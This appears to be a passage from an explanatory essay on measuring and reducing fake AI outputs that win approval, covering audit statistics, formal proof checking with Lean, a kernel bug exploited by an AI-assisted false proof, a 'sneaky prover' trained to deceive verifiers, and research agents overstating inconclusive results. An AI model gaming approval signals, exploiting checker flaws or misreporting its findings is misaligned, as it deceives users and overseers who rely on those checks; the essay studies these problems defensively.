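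To find the uncertainty in step 4, suppose a fraction f of the approved texts are fakes and the auditors recognise every fake. The chance that 60 random texts are all genuine is (1 − f)^60, which is 4.6% if f is 5% and 16% if f is 3%. So if an audit of 60 texts finds no fakes, the fake rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence, in line with the rule of three. The table gives the highest fake rate consistent with other audit results at the same confidence.

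| Texts audited | No fakes found | One fake found | Three fakes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 34.4% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

Real auditors miss some fakes. If they catch 80% of them and find none in 60 texts, the true rate of fakes could still be about 6%. They miss far more if they check only part of each text to save money. If a fake proof has one false lemma among 50, an auditor who checks five random lemmas will find it only 10% of the time.

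Sampling separately from each range of scores makes step 5 more efficient. Suppose a model writes 10,000 texts and the user audits 60 of the 100 with the highest scores and 60 of the next 900. The user finds 18 fakes in the first group (30%) and six in the second (10%). Weighting the groups by size gives a fake rate of 12% for the top 1,000 texts. A single random sample of 60 from the top 1,000 would have included about six texts from the top 100, too few to show that fakes are more common among them.

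With 60 audits per group, a gap between 30% and 10% is unlikely to be chance, since it is 2.8 times its standard error. A gap between 20% and 10% would require about 200 audits per group to be equally clear.

### The warning sign

The user should worry when approval rises while audited quality stays flat or falls. Noise in the ratings is enough to make quality rise more slowly than the score, but if quality has stopped rising, the bar has probably reached the hacking threshold.

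With yes-or-no verdicts, a developer can multiply the approval rate by the share of approved texts that pass the audit to get the share of all outputs that are both approved and genuine. Suppose retraining raises the approval rate from 20% to 30% and the fake rate among approved texts from 10% to 40%. The share of outputs that are approved and genuine is 18% both before and after retraining, so the whole increase in approvals comes from fakes.

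If an audit finds many fakes, the developer can use it as a filter and discard them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 approved texts are fakes and the auditors catch 90% of them. Discarding those 270 leaves 30 fakes among 730 texts, which lowers the rate from 30% to 4.1%. But the remaining 30 are the fakes that these auditors miss. If they repeat the audit and make the same mistakes, they will report a rate of zero. The audit has become another approval signal, so measuring the remaining fakes requires a different check. If the developer trains on the 730 texts, the model also learns from 30 fakes of the kind that passes the audit.

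Audit results can influence selection even if nobody discards a text because of them. Suppose a user tries 20 prompts, each with a true fake rate of 10%, and audits 60 approved texts from each. There is about a 66% chance that at least one prompt will show two fakes or fewer, an apparent rate of at most 3.3%. A user who picks that prompt because of its low rate is doing best-of-20 selection on the audit results. Auditing new texts from the chosen prompt would correct the estimate.

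### Conditions other than approval

An audit measures the problem. To reduce it, the user can replace the raters' verdict with a condition that fewer fakes meet.

| Condition | What it rules out | What can still pass | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Invalid steps | A valid proof of the wrong statement | Translating the statement and confirming the translation |
| Reproduced experiment | Invented results and most flukes | A repeatable result with the wrong explanation | Doing the experiment again |
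| Outcome observed later | Predictions that fail | Lucky predictions, and harm that comes later still | Waiting |
| Raters with different blind spots | Errors that only some raters miss | Errors that all of them miss | Finding raters who differ but are still competent |
| Critics paid to find errors | Errors that someone can demonstrate | Errors that nobody finds | Rewards, and time spent on false alarms |
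| Records of how the text was made | Undisclosed selection | Honest mistakes | Keeping and publishing the records |

Reproducing a result is most useful when the result was selected from many tests in the same study. If an agent tests 20 ideas that don't work, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work. If the agent repeats that one experiment with new data, the chance of a second false positive is 5%. But running the same code again will repeat any bug that caused the original result, so it is safer to rewrite the code from scratch.

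Later outcomes are hard for an author to fake, but luck can still produce good ones. Someone who guesses on ten even-odds questions gets at least eight right about 5.5% of the time. Among 1,000 guessers, about 55 would have such a record, and a user who kept only the advisers with good records would keep all of these lucky guessers.

Records of failed attempts matter because approval means less when nobody knows how many there were. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, its entry in an experiment with research-level mathematics problems, discloses that people chose some of the answers as the best of a few attempts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers who submit AI-written papers to conferences can submit many and report only the acceptances. If each poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits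 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

Conference review is also noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review.

### Critics, and training models to be checkable

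Unlike an ordinary rater, a paid critic has a reason to look for faults. The critic can also make judging easier, because confirming that an equation fails for n = 3 takes less work than confirming a whole proof. Finding no errors is weaker evidence than finding one, because the text may be sound or the critics may have had too little time or too small a reward.

Another approach is to train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems. They trained a small "verifier" model to predict whether solutions were correct, and a larger "prover" model to write solutions in two roles, helpful and sneaky. They rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the sneaky prover for wrong ones that it accepted. They then trained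 the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the cycle.

As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool. People working under a time limit became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. So the method made honest solutions easier to judge, but it also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people. The method needed the correct answers during training to decide which solutions to reward, so it cannot start with problems that nobody can grade.

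*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) is a successor for harder mathematics. Its verifier reads a proof in ordinary language, lists the faults and gives a score. Since a verifier could get a good mark by inventing faults in a bad proof, a second model checks whether the listed faults exist. The proof writer is trained to raise the verifier's score, which makes that score an approval signal, so a fair audit of the proofs would need a different judge.

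Other developers use a fixed program instead of a learned verifier. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, a system from the startup Axiom that turns a problem into formal language and develops a proof, while a separate checker verifies every step.

### What a proof checker settles

Lean is the most popular formal proof checker among mathematicians. Its library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

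Formal proof used to take too much work to serve as a routine condition. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI had generated 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Formal verification is now feasible for ordinary papers too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions for verifying one's own results that require only a subscription to a frontier AI model.

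If Lean accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the stated assumptions. The tone, style and length of the surrounding text don't affect the result, and neither do invented references. As with the Erdős problems, though, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. This version states that if n is at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

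This mistake is harmless, since Lean rejects any attempted proof of a false statement. The dangerous mistakes make a theorem easier to prove. For example, if a translation accidentally requires n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem covers no cases and has a one-line proof.

The length of a statement, including its definitions, largely determines how hard it is to check. Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The definitions its statement depends on take up about 5,600 lines, mostly in a library that AI wrote. Xena had found nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

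That evidence is stronger than it may sound, because a random slip in a long definition will often make a theorem false, and then no proof exists. The argument is weaker if the same system writes both the statement and the proof and is rewarded for finishing, since the reward then favours slips that make the theorem easier to prove. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), by seven specialists in formal proof, supports a large formalization effort but warns that a badly done one would probably cause lasting damage.

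### Guarding the checker

Lean's documentation recommends a tool called comparator for checking proofs from untrusted sources, and gives proof marketplaces and "unaligned AI" as examples. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment, and comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation so that malicious code cannot interfere. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a proof that passes establishes the user's statement, uses only axioms that the user permitted, and is accepted by Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step. Without this limit on axioms, a proof could assume its conclusion as an axiom.

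The guarantee depends on the kernel being correct, and in July 2026 a bug in Lean's kernel let it accept an invalid proof. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. Lean's developers submitted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

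According to release notes from Lean (2026), the exploit worked even through comparator. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have the bug, but Kumar demonstrated that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. As with raters, a second checker protects well against accidents but less well against an author who searches for a proof that defeats both.

Proof checkers have an advantage over human raters because developers can fix a bug for good, recheck old proofs, and look for other bugs before anyone exploits them. The version of Lean released in September 2026 fixed three more flaws of this kind, all found by using AI to attack the kernel.

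### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

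The earlier bound on fakes gives a rough limit here because the number of attempts is known. If 1% of the 4,000 attempts had produced convincing fakes, there would be 40 of them, so at most about 11% of the 372 results could be fake. If 5% had, the limit would be 54%. The true rate isn't known, so the case for these results depends on the checks that followed.

OpenAI made the first correction within a day, withdrawing three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By 10 October another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

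About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and the three withdrawn ones had none. This is weak statistical evidence for Lean, because all three failed because of the same error and a paper picked at random had a 55% chance of lacking code. The better reason to trust the checked papers is that Lean would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. OpenAI similarly warned in its notes on the release that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

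But the presence of Lean code is itself only an observation. Xena found that for about 38 of 290 theorems with code, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. A reader who keeps every paper with Lean code would therefore include dozens whose main result no computer has checked.

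A stricter condition is that the code compiles, states the main theorem and, in the judgement of someone who reads Lean, matches the paper. This is easy to check for some results. For example, the release includes a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. As of mid-November, however, nobody had systematically run these checks across the release, although Xena saw no reason to expect failures.

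Compiling can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Xena's writer to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the writer's computer ran out of memory. The code compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The roughly 400 papers without Lean code would suit an ordinary audit. The 17 known corrections can't be used to estimate what share of the papers are wrong, because readers chose which papers to examine and may have started with the famous problems. If specialists checked 60 randomly chosen papers and all of them held up, fewer than 20 in the whole group would probably be wrong.

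Such an audit should also record which papers depend on which. The release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions (Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers). That proof relies on two other new results in the release. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of being right, the final result would have an 86% chance. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises further formal proofs as they become available, and starting with the papers that many others depend on would make sense.

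People still have to answer some questions after a proof of the right statement has been verified. In August 2026, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported on mathematicians who wanted OpenAI to meet the field's academic standards. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for correctness and met the standards expected of human mathematicians. A proof checker cannot settle such a dispute, because credit, originality and importance aren't part of the formal statement.

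### Research without a proof checker

In most research, no program can check whether the work is good, so Kirgis and colleagues looked for the best available human judges. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers, and who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

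The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets, some of them synthetic, and presented inconclusive negative results as substantial findings. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same faults.

The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The reviewers were right in this case, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction. Filtering for the AI reviewers' approval would have returned nothing, which is better than returning a flawed paper that sounds confident, but no more useful.

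The original authors' verdicts are a good example of a check held back from selection, since the agents could not revise in response to them. But the authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample, and newer models have appeared since.

When success can be expressed as a number, measuring it can replace expert judgement. Suppose an agent has to invent a method of training models that works as well as a recent human one, and it reports in its write-up that it nearly succeeded. Someone who reads only the write-up may well believe it. Running the agent's method shows how much of the human method's gain it achieves, and the wording of the write-up cannot affect that figure. Kirgis and colleagues describe such tests as objective, repeatable and cheap to scale, but the tests work only when researchers can specify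 in advance what to measure.

### What remains uncheckable

Expert opinion is the best check available for some properties, such as whether a theory is illuminating or a research question is worth asking. Experts may all make the same mistake about these properties, and they will then report a low fake rate however many texts they audit. An audit also cannot reveal the intentions behind a text if an author who manipulates verifiers has made it correct in every respect they examine.

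Ruling out rare failures would take too many audits. By the rule of three, an auditor would have to check about 30,000 approved texts and find no disasters to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

Later outcomes don't help much with rare events either. Suppose a user asks for a plan to prevent a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year. Even with a useless plan, ten years would pass without the disaster about 90% of the time. Waiting therefore does little to distinguish a good plan from a persuasive but useless one, and the user has to judge the plan by the argument for it.
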